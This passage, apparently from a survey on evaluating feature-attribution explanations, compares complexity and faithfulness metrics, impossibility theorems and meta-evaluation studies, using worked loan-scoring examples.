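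Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested effective complexity on one news excerpt, about mercenaries accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea. Three attribution methods each gave 25 words a non-zero attribution, so counting those words didn't distinguish the methods. Their effective complexities were 17 for the plain gradient, 13 for the gradient multiplied by the input, and 6 for integrated gradients, whose top words included "coup", "equatorial" and "guinea". They then kept each method's top words and replaced all the others with random ones. The classifier still chose the original topic in 77%, 75% and 76% of cases respectively, so for this excerpt 6 words did about as well as 17.

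The metric includes a faithfulness requirement, so a high value doesn't always mean a longer explanation. In another test, on a mathematical function with six inputs, two of which have no effect, the same three methods all gave non-zero attributions to the correct four inputs. Two of the methods had an effective complexity of 3. Integrated gradients had 4, although its list was the same length as the others, because it ranked an influential input below two weaker ones.

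The result also depends on the tolerance and on what replaces the other features. In the loan example, the attributions against zero rank the features as income, debt, years in job, while those against the average rank them as years in job, income, debt. The table gives the error in the applicant's score of 410 when the tester resets the remaining features to a fixed baseline value, which keeps the arithmetic shorter than redrawing them.

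| Features kept | Income first, others reset to zero | Years first, others reset to zero | Income first, others reset to average | Years first, others reset to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| Top 1 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Top 2 | 30 | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| All 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 40 points and a reset to zero, the income-first ranking has an effective complexity of 2 and the years-first ranking has 3. Resetting to the average instead swaps these values. Raising the tolerance to 85 points with a reset to zero also reverses the order, because the years-first ranking drops to 1 while the income-first ranking stays at 2.

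### What a person would notice

People notice how many items they have to read. The count measures this directly, and so does effective complexity if the software shows only the top k features. Entropy and the Gini index measure how unequal the attributions are, which a reader can see in a bar chart but may not notice in a column of numbers. Subhash and colleagues say entropy is computationally convenient but may not match how people think of complexity.

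Shuffling the attributions among the features doesn't change the count, the entropy or the Gini index. A heatmap with 100 bright pixels in one block over a dog's ear therefore gets the same scores as one with those pixels scattered over the photograph. One proxy for visual complexity is the heatmap's compressed file size. Uniform or repetitive areas compress well, so the single block gives a smaller file than the scattered pixels. But the size also depends on the resolution, the colour scale and the file format, and noise too faint to see can make the file larger.

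None of these formulas accounts for how readers group related features. If the lender's model took twelve equal monthly incomes instead of one annual figure, the count for an explanation based entirely on income would rise from 1 to 12 and its entropy from 0 to 2.48. Most readers would still see one thing, the applicant's salary. Measures for explanations made of if-then rules come closer to accounting for this. Subhash and colleagues describe a scheme by Narayanan and colleagues that counts the lines, the terms per explanation, the repeated terms and the "cognitive chunks", meaning the distinct concepts the explanation uses. Someone has to decide what counts as one concept, and a banker and an applicant could decide differently.

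Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat the choice of features as a separate source of complexity. Before explaining a prediction, a researcher may simplify the features, for instance by sorting exact measurements into ranges. They measure this simplification by the mutual information between the original and processed features, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Lower values count as simpler. In data about the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible, sorting ten measurements of their writing into ranges lowered the mutual information from 8.80 to 0.92. Overwriting three random features with a meaningless value also lowered it, to 3.70, but nobody would find the corrupted data easier to understand.

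They pair this measure with a check on how much the processed features reveal about the model's prediction. That check didn't detect the corruption either, scoring 0.51 for the corrupted features and 0.49 for the originals. On the copyist's page they examined, however, the corrupted features made LIME count some evidence for the prediction as evidence against it.

### When a simple explanation can't be faithful

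A complexity score is meaningless without a check on faithfulness. An explanation that assigns zero to every feature has a count of 0, the best possible, but contains no information. The entropy and the Gini index are undefined here because both divide by the total attribution. But an explanation that names the same single feature for every applicant, without running the model, gets a perfect score on both.

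How much faithfulness an explanation must give up to be simple depends on the model. If the lender scored applicants on income alone, an attribution with a number for income and zeros for every other feature would be exact and as short as possible. Subhash and colleagues also see no tension between faithfulness and simplicity when the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

At the other extreme, suppose a model outputs the number of "yes" answers to 100 questions, and an applicant has answered yes to all 100. Each yes adds 1 to the output compared with a no. The faithful attribution is therefore a list of 100 equal numbers, with the highest possible entropy (4.61) and a Gini index of 0. Any list of only ten answers leaves out 90 of the 100 points. Yet the sentence "the score is the number of yes answers" describes the model perfectly. Part of the conflict therefore comes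 from explaining a model with one number per feature, and a different kind of explanation can avoid that part.

Most models fall between these extremes. If A and B were exact attributions for additive models, leaving out A's three small features would lose only 3% of the total, while leaving out either of B's features would lose half. The entropy of a faithful attribution mostly describes how the model spreads its reliance over the features, so a method can get a worse complexity score for reporting that spread correctly.

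Subhash and colleagues report the same conflict for images. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two methods that trace a classifier's output back to the pixels, produce clean heatmaps that are unfaithful to the model. Maps of the plain gradient are more faithful but noisier. Smoothing makes a heatmap easier to read, but it reduced faithfulness in experiments by Bansal and colleagues that Subhash and colleagues cite.

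Averaging several methods can make an explanation more complex. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations of the same prediction, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features. The researchers designed procedures for combining explanations without exceeding the entropy of any of the originals. In this example, the combined explanation can include only one feature, so it must leave out everything that one of the two methods found.

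Another way to reduce the conflict is to change the model. Chalasani and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the training examples include small alterations chosen to make the model fail. They proved that, in simple networks and under certain assumptions, this pushes the weights of weakly relevant features towards zero. For a spam classifier, the Gini index of the attributions rose by 0.17, with a 0.9% drop in accuracy. For a clothing image classifier, it rose by 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the attribution method, with a 4.7% drop. The explanations became simpler because the model relied on fewer features, not because the explanation method left anything out. But adversarial training produces a different model, so it doesn't help an auditor examining one already in use.

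### Reporting the whole trade-off

Gilpin and colleagues propose judging an explanation method along the whole curve from its most understandable explanations to its most complete ones, instead of at one point. They use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes the system and in how many situations it lets a user anticipate the system's behaviour, not whether the attributions have the right sum. They consider it unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description if users can't understand its limits, so they want systems to also offer more detailed versions.

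LIME can produce such a curve, because it chooses its linear model by minimising

infidelity + λ × complexity

where complexity can be the number of non-zero coefficients. A large λ gives a short explanation, and lowering λ allows more features in exchange for a closer fit. A researcher who reports results for only one λ has already chosen a point on the trade-off for the user.

Each column of errors in the loan table above is also a trade-off curve, and two of these curves cross when the other features are reset to zero. The years-first ranking has the smaller error for one feature (80 against 90), but the income-first ranking has a much smaller error for two (30 against 120). Comparing the rankings at only one length would miss this reversal. When the other features are reset to the average, the years-first ranking has the smaller error at both lengths. Because the result depends on the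 baseline, a researcher has to justify that choice as well as the faithfulness metric on one axis and the complexity metric on the other.

The curve also doesn't show how complex an explanation should be. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who may have little time and needs every listed feature to make a difference, with a scientist studying protein interactions. The scientist may spend longer on the explanation and accept some false leads to avoid missing a discovery. Subhash and colleagues also mention interfaces that push users to engage with more complex explanations, which could make a longer, more faithful explanation practical for the same person.

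Once a tolerance for error is set, the level of detail can be chosen automatically. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, did this for written explanations of mathematical formulas. One language model described a formula at the lowest of five levels of detail, and a second tried to reconstruct the formula from the text. If the reconstruction was off by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the data at any of 200 test points, the first model tried again at the next level. The procedure succeeded in 84% of 250 runs. In 63% of the successful runs, it stopped at the second level, where the first model was told to name each term and the direction of its effect.

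Directions alone wouldn't be enough to recover a formula's coefficients, so the texts probably contained more detail than the level implies. The level describes the instruction given to the writer and doesn't measure a reader's effort. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether experts find the explanations useful.

The right tolerance also depends on what the user wants to know. In the loan example, when omitted features are reset to their averages, keeping only years in the job gives a score of 480, which would wrongly imply approval. Adding income gives 440, so two features are enough to reproduce the refusal. An applicant who wants to know the exact gap of 40 points needs all three features. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses debt at all needs to see debt, but this ranking puts it last, so a short explanation would omit it however small the explanation's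 error.

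## Why no single definition has been agreed

Researchers have proposed five reasons for the lack of agreement, and these call for different responses. If everyone is measuring one quantity with varying success, the field needs a better metric. If one word covers several quantities, a standard could at least give them separate names. But if the right quantity depends on how someone will use the explanation, a committee can't choose it before knowing that use.

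### An incomplete requirement

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers were treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, which may be a standard that no explanation can meet. They called for measuring it by degree instead, but the metrics use different scales. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they went further and called the faithfulness requirement itself "vague and incomplete".

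Jacovi and Goldberg are concerned with the gap between how a model produces an explanation and what people assume when they read it. Suppose one part of a lender's system picks three entries from an application, and another part decides using only those three. The entries are faithful in one sense, since the second part used nothing else, and a loan officer will assume that they are the reasons for a refusal. But the first part could have already made the decision and signalled it through its choice of entries, for instance by including the date of birth whenever the answer is no. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to be true of the process that readers assume, which they call aligned faithfulness.

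Shanklin and colleagues also consider the requirement incomplete, but distinguish three kinds of disagreement that could produce conflicting metrics. People may hold rival concepts, as they do with fairness. They may share a concept but fill in its details differently for different settings, which Shanklin and colleagues call specification. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but measure it with different errors, in which case checking whether the measurements converge should settle the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics differ mainly in specification.

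Part of their case rests on the scheme in which they rewrote eight metrics. The scheme admits only metrics that score an explanation using the model's outputs on original and altered inputs, so the eight appear to share a standard of accuracy and to differ only in the details. Suppose two lenders have programs that always give the same applicant the same score. One uses the formula from the loan example. The other also looks up the postcode, adds 50 points for some areas and subtracts them later. Every metric in the scheme would give an explanation the same score for both programs, because their outputs never differ. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must describe the steps inside the program has a rival concept of faithfulness and would reject all eight metrics.

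The choice of metrics therefore favours their answer. Besides ROAR, the scheme would leave out the randomisation test, which scrambles the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes. *Position* lists this test among the tests of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to the measures within their scope.

The scheme is also weak evidence against measurement error as the cause. It has to reproduce each metric's ranking exactly, so it treats any two formulas that ever rank explanations differently as two specifications. AOPC computed with 9 × 9 pixel squares would count as different from AOPC computed with 8 × 8 squares, although most people would call them two attempts to measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues concede that some choices, such as the baseline, could be seen either as part of the definition or as a source of measurement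 error.

Their better argument doesn't depend on the choice of metrics. Checking accuracy requires a definite claim, and a list of attributions can be read as several different claims. A reader can take (12, 3, 2, 1) as four predicted falls in the score, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the top two features. Those two can then be read as features the model needs or as features that are enough by themselves. The four-feature example had three winners because it tested different readings of this sort.

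A developer could therefore easily improve the explanation by attaching a sentence that defines the numbers, such as "each number is the fall in the score when this feature alone is reset to the average". The right test would then be infidelity with exactly those resets, rather than comprehensiveness for the top two features. But defining the numbers would not establish that anybody needs this information.

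### Nothing to check the answer against

A model's accuracy is much easier to measure than the quality of its explanations, because real test data include the right answers but not the correct explanations. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers therefore fall back on faithfulness metrics or human judgement, either of which can mislead them.

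This is true, but it can't be the main reason the definitions conflict. The loan model is fully visible and still has two defensible attributions. Researchers can also construct data for which they know the right explanation, but they first have to decide what "right" means.

An example from Haufe and colleagues shows why that decision matters. A model has to predict a target Y from two features, X₁ and X₂. X₂ is unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly, so the model needs X₂ to cancel the −X₂ term in X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A more realistic case is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading.

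If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2, and the model outputs −2 + 3 = 1. Resetting X₂ to 0 while leaving X₁ alone changes the output to −2, so an explanation that gives X₂ a large attribution scores well on a removal test. But if X₂ had really been 4, X₁ would have been −3 and the output would still have been 1.

Whether X₂ counts as important depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model uses X₂, but a doctor looking for signs of disease would be misled by an explanation that marks it as important. Haufe and colleagues are mostly concerned with questions like the doctor's and want any feature with a non-zero attribution to be statistically associated with the target. They list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that break this condition, although for Shapley values the result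 can depend on how the method treats absent features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same condition but describes it as a tentative definition of importance.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports experiments on synthetic data with known suppressors, in which various methods failed to dismiss the suppressors as unimportant. According to the paper, how often this matters in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications. The benchmark has a right answer only because its designers adopted the statistical condition. The engineer would need a benchmark that marked X₂ as important.

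### What the theorems rule out

Perhaps no definition could work everywhere, however carefully someone chose it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods do the same kind of calculation. Each fits a simple model g to the real model f around the input x₀:

g* = the g in G with the smallest average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

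G is the set of permitted simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. ξ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution Z called the neighbourhood. The error ℓ measures how far g is from f on the changed input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the error.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a LIME variant) | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
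| SmoothGrad (a smoothed gradient) | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Input plus noise shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Input times a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Input times a number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random sets of features zeroed, with exponential weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP (an estimator for SHAP) | Random sets of features zeroed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
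| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

The "no free lunch" theorem concerns an explanation's error outside the chosen neighbourhood. Take the simple model whose largest error over all inputs is as small as possible, and call that error d. Any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood.

For f(x) = x² with x between 0 and 2, and error measured as the absolute difference, the best straight line over the whole range is 2x − 0.5. It is off by at most 0.5, so d is 0.5. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2x − 1, which is off by at most 0.01 between 0.9 and 1.1, but at x = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4.

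So no line can be best in every neighbourhood, but some explanations are still better than others. For example, the line 2x + 100 is worse than 2x − 0.5 everywhere in the range. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may also be one that nobody cares about. If f is linear, d is 0 and the theorem doesn't apply. The framework also excludes some popular methods, including guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT.

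An experiment in the same paper should worry anyone choosing a metric more than the theorem does, because the best-scoring methods changed with the way features were altered. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should hardly change the output. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A faithfulness metric tests the model on a particular neighbourhood of altered inputs, and it tends to favour methods that approximate the model over that same neighbourhood.

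Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by a sanity check. If the model is simple enough to be in G, the method should return the model itself. In the loan example, the plain gradient passes because it returns the weights 4, −6 and 10. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero fails because it returns the weights multiplied by the inputs, which are +200, −120 and +30. The check is sensible for someone who wants the weights, but an applicant who asks how many points their income contributed, compared with having no income, wants the +200 from integrated gradients.

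### When the attributions fit opposite models

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer from attributions. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

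Suppose that two lenders use the same formula for income and debt but award different points for years in the job.

| Years in job | Points from lender A | Points from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 8 (baseline) | 80 | 80 |

The points change steadily between the rows. An applicant with 3 years gets an attribution of 30 − 80 = −50 from both lenders, and the other attributions also match. Staying another year would gain 10 points with lender A and lose 10 with lender B. Because the attributions are identical, the applicant can't use any rule for reading them to work out whether staying would gain or lose points.

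The theorem generalises this as a test between two hypotheses, for instance that a small increase in a feature raises the score or that it lowers it. Specificity is the test's success rate on the worst model for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second hypothesis. For any complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a perfect test would give 2. The theorem assumes a baseline that extends outside the range the user is asking about and a class of models rich enough to include shapes like lender B's. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

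Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond worst cases like lender B. First, they prove that for a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, for a certain range of baselines. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at finding which direction raised the output or which features the output was sensitive to. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

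The gradient distinguishes lenders A and B, since it is +10 for one and −10 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to a small enough change, but it may reveal very little about larger ones. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), if the model could be any polynomial, the gradient at one point is uninformative about the outputs elsewhere, because for any finite set of other points, some polynomial has that gradient and passes through all of them. The gradient becomes informative if the user knows that the model's slopes are bounded and change smoothly.

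Two further results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving numbers to groups. In the four-feature example, one number for C and D together could include the 19-point drop that was missing from their separate numbers. But four features have 15 possible groups, so somebody has to choose which ones to report. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that such features can have opposite rankings in equally good models. For example, if a lender retrains its model and the new version relies on monthly instead of annual income, a faithful ranking has to change, so it isn't stable.

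Researchers could still agree on a definition despite these theorems. If they chose completeness, SHAP would always satisfy it, but the applicant with 3 years in the job would still not know whether to stay. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then running the model on changed inputs. Here that takes one extra run, with 4 years in the job instead of 3.

### Definitions that nobody tied to a use

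Nofshin and colleagues argue that researchers can't agree on how to formalise a property because they wrote their definitions without starting from a task or checking the formulas against people's performance. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that only about 20% of the papers it reviewed evaluated explanations with users.

The counts in *Position* are consistent with this. It examined 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 17% proposed a new metric, but only 11% included a user study. A language model produced these counts by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Its answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a random sample of 25 questions. Errors at that rate probably don't explain the large gap between 56% and 11%, but they might explain smaller differences.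 The papers covered all kinds of explanation, and only 18% were about feature attribution and heatmaps.

These figures show that researchers seldom test with users and that they disagree on definitions, but not that one causes the other. The argument for a causal link is that a specific task rules out some metrics. The applicant deciding whether to stay in the job needs to know the effect of one more year, so a metric that sets the years in the job to zero tests the wrong change. An engineer deleting unused inputs needs to know whether any value of a feature changes the output. A metric that averages over random subsets of features is of little use to either of them.

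A task may still leave choices about the definition open, and people's performance can't settle all of them. If researchers defined faithfulness as whatever improves performance, they would have to call the random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's question-answering example faithful. User studies can show which properties matter for a task, but researchers still need a separate account of what makes an explanation accurate.

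### Problems that nobody stated formally

Haufe and colleagues see a more basic fault, which is that researchers often publish an algorithm without stating what problem it solves, so its output becomes the definition of a correct answer. They cite LIME, whose inventors never defined which features it should highlight. They propose that researchers first ask users what they need to know and turn that into a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it, test it on data with known answers, and improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

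A refused loan applicant could have at least two such problems. One is to find the smallest change that would get the loan approved, which requires only the model. The other is to find a change that would make the applicant more likely to repay, which requires knowing what causes people to default. Current attribution methods don't provide that knowledge. Stating a question formally can also show that the available data can't answer it. Haufe and colleagues cite Karimi and colleagues, who formalised the search for the smallest real-world action that would change a model's output. In general, this search requires complete knowledge of the causes behind the data, which observations alone can't provide, so Karimi and colleagues developed methods for people with partial knowledge.

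Formalising a problem shifts part of the disagreement to the earlier choice of which problem to solve. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem matches what the user meant, and they suggest that teams from several disciplines seek consensus. But a banker and a consumer advocate on such a team might well want different problems solved.

*Position* calls for similar changes. Only 11% of the papers in its survey formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. It also answers several objections to putting definitions first. One objection is that existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on, but *Position* replies that a theory can set goals for future methods instead. Another is that deep learning succeeded with methods first and theory later. *Position* replies that predictive performance gave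 deep learning a clear measure of progress, which explainability lacks.

The reply is persuasive for published research, but practitioners might disagree. Of the 34 people surveyed for *Position*, 44.1% said explanation methods had helped them significantly and another 32.4% said moderately, even though there were no agreed definitions. But the sample is small, and people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond. The analysts described earlier became more confident without performing better, so self-reports are also a poor guide here.

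### Which remedies fit together

Improving a metric helps only where researchers already agree on what it should measure. Sampling more subsets for faithfulness correlation, or searching more thoroughly for the worst case in a robustness score, reduces error, but it can't resolve the disagreement between the engineer and the doctor about the suppressor variable.

A standard would help reduce the confusion over names. Subhash and colleagues want standard terms and notation, with the formula chosen to suit the context. A standard could also require every paper to report the baseline, the perturbations and whether a higher score is better. Those rules would prevent much needless disagreement, but requiring everyone to use a single metric, such as comprehensiveness, would hide the remaining disagreement without resolving it.

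Most of the diagnoses suggest choosing a metric for each use. If attributions have no fixed meaning, the use can determine one. If no explanation fits every neighbourhood, the use determines which neighbourhood matters. It also determines the task that Nofshin and colleagues ask for and the problem that Haufe and colleagues want stated. Researchers lack a true explanation to compare against, but they can build test cases with known answers once they have defined the question.

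The researchers still disagree about who should decide what an attribution means and how to test the result. Jacovi and Goldberg start from what readers assume. If most applicants read −50 beside "years in job" as a reason to leave, the explanation would fail under aligned faithfulness even though the arithmetic is correct. Shanklin and colleagues start from the purpose and rules of the setting, so a clearer label might be enough.

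Haufe and colleagues think human judgement is not enough on its own, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that relies on a pattern nobody knew about. *Position* accepts an automatic metric only after researchers have validated it as a proxy for how well people perform a particular task. It treats the value of a property such as sparsity as a hypothesis to test. It considers faithfulness necessary for most purposes, but makes an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one output.

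## Experiments that test the metrics themselves

The four-feature example left open how often faithfulness metrics conflict on trained models, and whether one of the conflicting metrics is right. Researchers study both questions by testing the metrics themselves, which is called meta-evaluation.

Conflicts between metrics are easy to find in real data. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four attribution methods to explain why a classifier judged a one-line film review to be positive. One of the methods, word omission, deletes one word at a time and records the change in the output. Sufficiency ranked word omission first and LIME last. The order was reversed under a metric that deletes words in order of importance and counts how many must go before the predicted class changes, with LIME first and word omission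 last.

### How often faithfulness metrics agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how reliable the metrics are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020). They borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, where a good test should give similar results whichever examiner marks it. They treated each image as an examiner, so a reliable metric should rank the attribution methods in much the same order on every image. They found that the metrics could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent. Barr and colleagues reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) that metrics also disagreed on tabular data.

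In a later and much larger study, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC with 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity. They applied these to photographs and medical images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three model architectures for each type of data, and ranked the methods from best to worst on each metric. The table shows the faithfulness ranks of three methods on images. LRP attention, a method for transformers (the architecture behind most language models), combines their attention weights with relevance scores.

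| Metric | Occlusion | LRP attention | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Insertion | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Deletion | 15 | 6 | 16 |
| IROF (removes image segments) | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| ROAD (removes pixels) | 8 | 1 | 11 |
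| Sufficiency | 10 | 17 | 8 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 6 | 17 |

LRP attention came first on three of the metrics and last on sufficiency. A researcher would recommend it based on ROAD alone but warn against it based on sufficiency alone. Occlusion came third on region perturbation and sixteenth on pixel flipping, although both metrics remove parts of the image in order of importance and measure how the score changes.

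Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 have a standard deviation of 4.9. The standard deviation is 5.1 in the occlusion column and 6.0 in the LRP attention column, so both are at least as scattered as random ranks. KernelSHAP's is only 2.7, because it ranks near the bottom on most of the metrics.

Klein and colleagues tested, for each method and each combination of dataset and model, whether the ranks from different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods based on Shapley values, including KernelSHAP. For four others, including occlusion and gradient × input, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, which is not far above the 10% or so expected from random ranks. The 27% is an average over all three properties, and the complexity metrics nearly always agreed, so the figure for faithfulness alone was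 probably lower. The amount of disagreement hardly depended on the dataset or the model architecture.

They propose using many metrics, averaging the ranks and reporting how far the ranks spread. The spread is useful because it helps identify cases like LRP attention. The average is harder to interpret because six of the eleven faithfulness metrics remove or restore parts of the input in order of importance, so it mostly reflects that one idea of faithfulness. Adding a few more versions of sufficiency would change which methods rank highest without providing any new information about the explanations.

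More recent results look better for the metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics on models that process scanned documents such as receipts and forms. Some of these models use the page image and word positions as well as the text. Rank correlations over eight datasets and four models showed that AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two related metrics correlated strongly with each other. A score based on sensitivity-n correlated with these five at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric.

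The experimental design probably explains part of the agreement. Saifullah and colleagues grouped the features into whole words and image patches, and nearly all their metrics that need a baseline used the same baseline values. This removes two of the choices that can make metrics diverge. The attribution methods used those baselines too. This may have helped occlusion rank as the most faithful method overall, because it replaces features with the same values the metrics use to test it. Han and colleagues found a similar advantage for methods whose neighbourhood matches the test.

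Two metrics can also correlate highly and still disagree about which method is best. If they rank 13 methods and agree on the bottom ten but put the top three in reverse order, their rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 / (13 × 168), or 0.98, even though they rank different methods first. In the document study, the simplest gradient methods scored badly on most metrics, and that alone would raise the correlations. Many of the differences between neighbouring methods were not statistically significant.

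Monotonicity and infidelity correlated with nothing because their scores varied too little. Monotonicity checks whether the output rises steadily as features are added, and the version in this study scores each explanation either 1 or 0. A single small dip produces a 0, so nearly every explanation got a 0. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues describe both metrics as unsuitable for their setting, but they used the version of infidelity that adds noise to the inputs, so their result may not apply to versions with other perturbations.

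Chan and colleagues also tested a metric called monotonicity and cite the same software toolkit for it, but their version is a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. It was among the better metrics in their experiments, so the earlier result does not count against every metric with that name.

Explanation methods that do well on the same metrics can still disagree with each other. In the document study, three methods stood out across all the criteria, and Saifullah and colleagues used them to examine how one model classifies documents. Raw attention put up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while integrated gradients attributed most of the importance to the text. Someone deciding whether the model still needs the image would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two methods they used.

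Faithfulness metrics for written explanations can also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain their own answers and used two metrics to label each explanation as faithful or unfaithful. One metric averages the scores from three tests, one of which checks whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions about it. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer. The two metrics gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations, on average across six datasets and four models.

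The labels may overstate how much the two metrics conflict. The first metric produces a score from 0 to 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If the other metric counted three quarters as faithful, the two would disagree on at least half of the explanations even if they ranked them all identically. The choice of metric still mattered when the researchers used each one to select explanations as examples for a small model solving maths problems. Compared with random selection, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points with one metric and by 41 with the other.

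### Complexity metrics that agree for the wrong reason

On images, the three complexity metrics in LATEC gave nearly the same rankings. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, came first on all three, and Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, came last. Yet Expected Gradients was also one of the best methods for faithfulness and robustness.

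Klein and colleagues were suspicious of this agreement. The metrics rated the heatmaps from attention methods and from Grad-CAM as relatively complex. Grad-CAM marks broad regions of an image, and to the researchers these maps looked more localised and less noisy than the ones that scored better. They attributed this to the formulas, which treat every pixel separately and so favour methods that mark the fewest pixels, wherever those pixels are. If all three metrics ignore position, their agreement doesn't show that position is unimportant to a viewer.

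The complexity metrics agreed less on other data. On 3D scans, gradient × input ranked second on two of them and twelfth on the third. In the document study, entropy, sparseness and a count of important features correlated moderately with one another, at about 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity correlated very weakly with entropy and sparseness, and not at all with the count. Saifullah and colleagues expected this, because effective complexity is the only one of the four that requires running the model on altered inputs.

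So a researcher could get complexity metrics to agree by choosing ones with similar formulas. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new complexity metrics or going back to user studies. They didn't ask viewers to rate the heatmaps, so they base this recommendation on their own impression of the maps and on the gap between computed and visual assessments in earlier papers.

### Inputs the model has never seen

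Most faithfulness metrics remove features and measure how the model's output changes, which can give misleading results even if everyone agrees on the formula. If the lender's model also uses age, resetting a 20-year-old applicant's time in the job to the average of 8 years creates someone who started work at 12. The training data contains nobody like that, so the model's output could be almost anything. A large change in the output might mean that the feature was important, or only that the input was strange. Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares or deleting words from a sentence causes the same problem.

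These artefacts can distort metrics for text classifiers. Chan and colleagues point out that a transformer's representation of each word depends on all the others, so deleting a few words can change the output dramatically. They also note that a classifier predicts some class even for an empty text. If that class matches the original prediction, deleting words is less likely to change the prediction, however good the explanation. A metric that counts deletions until the class changes will then give worse scores to explanations of that class.

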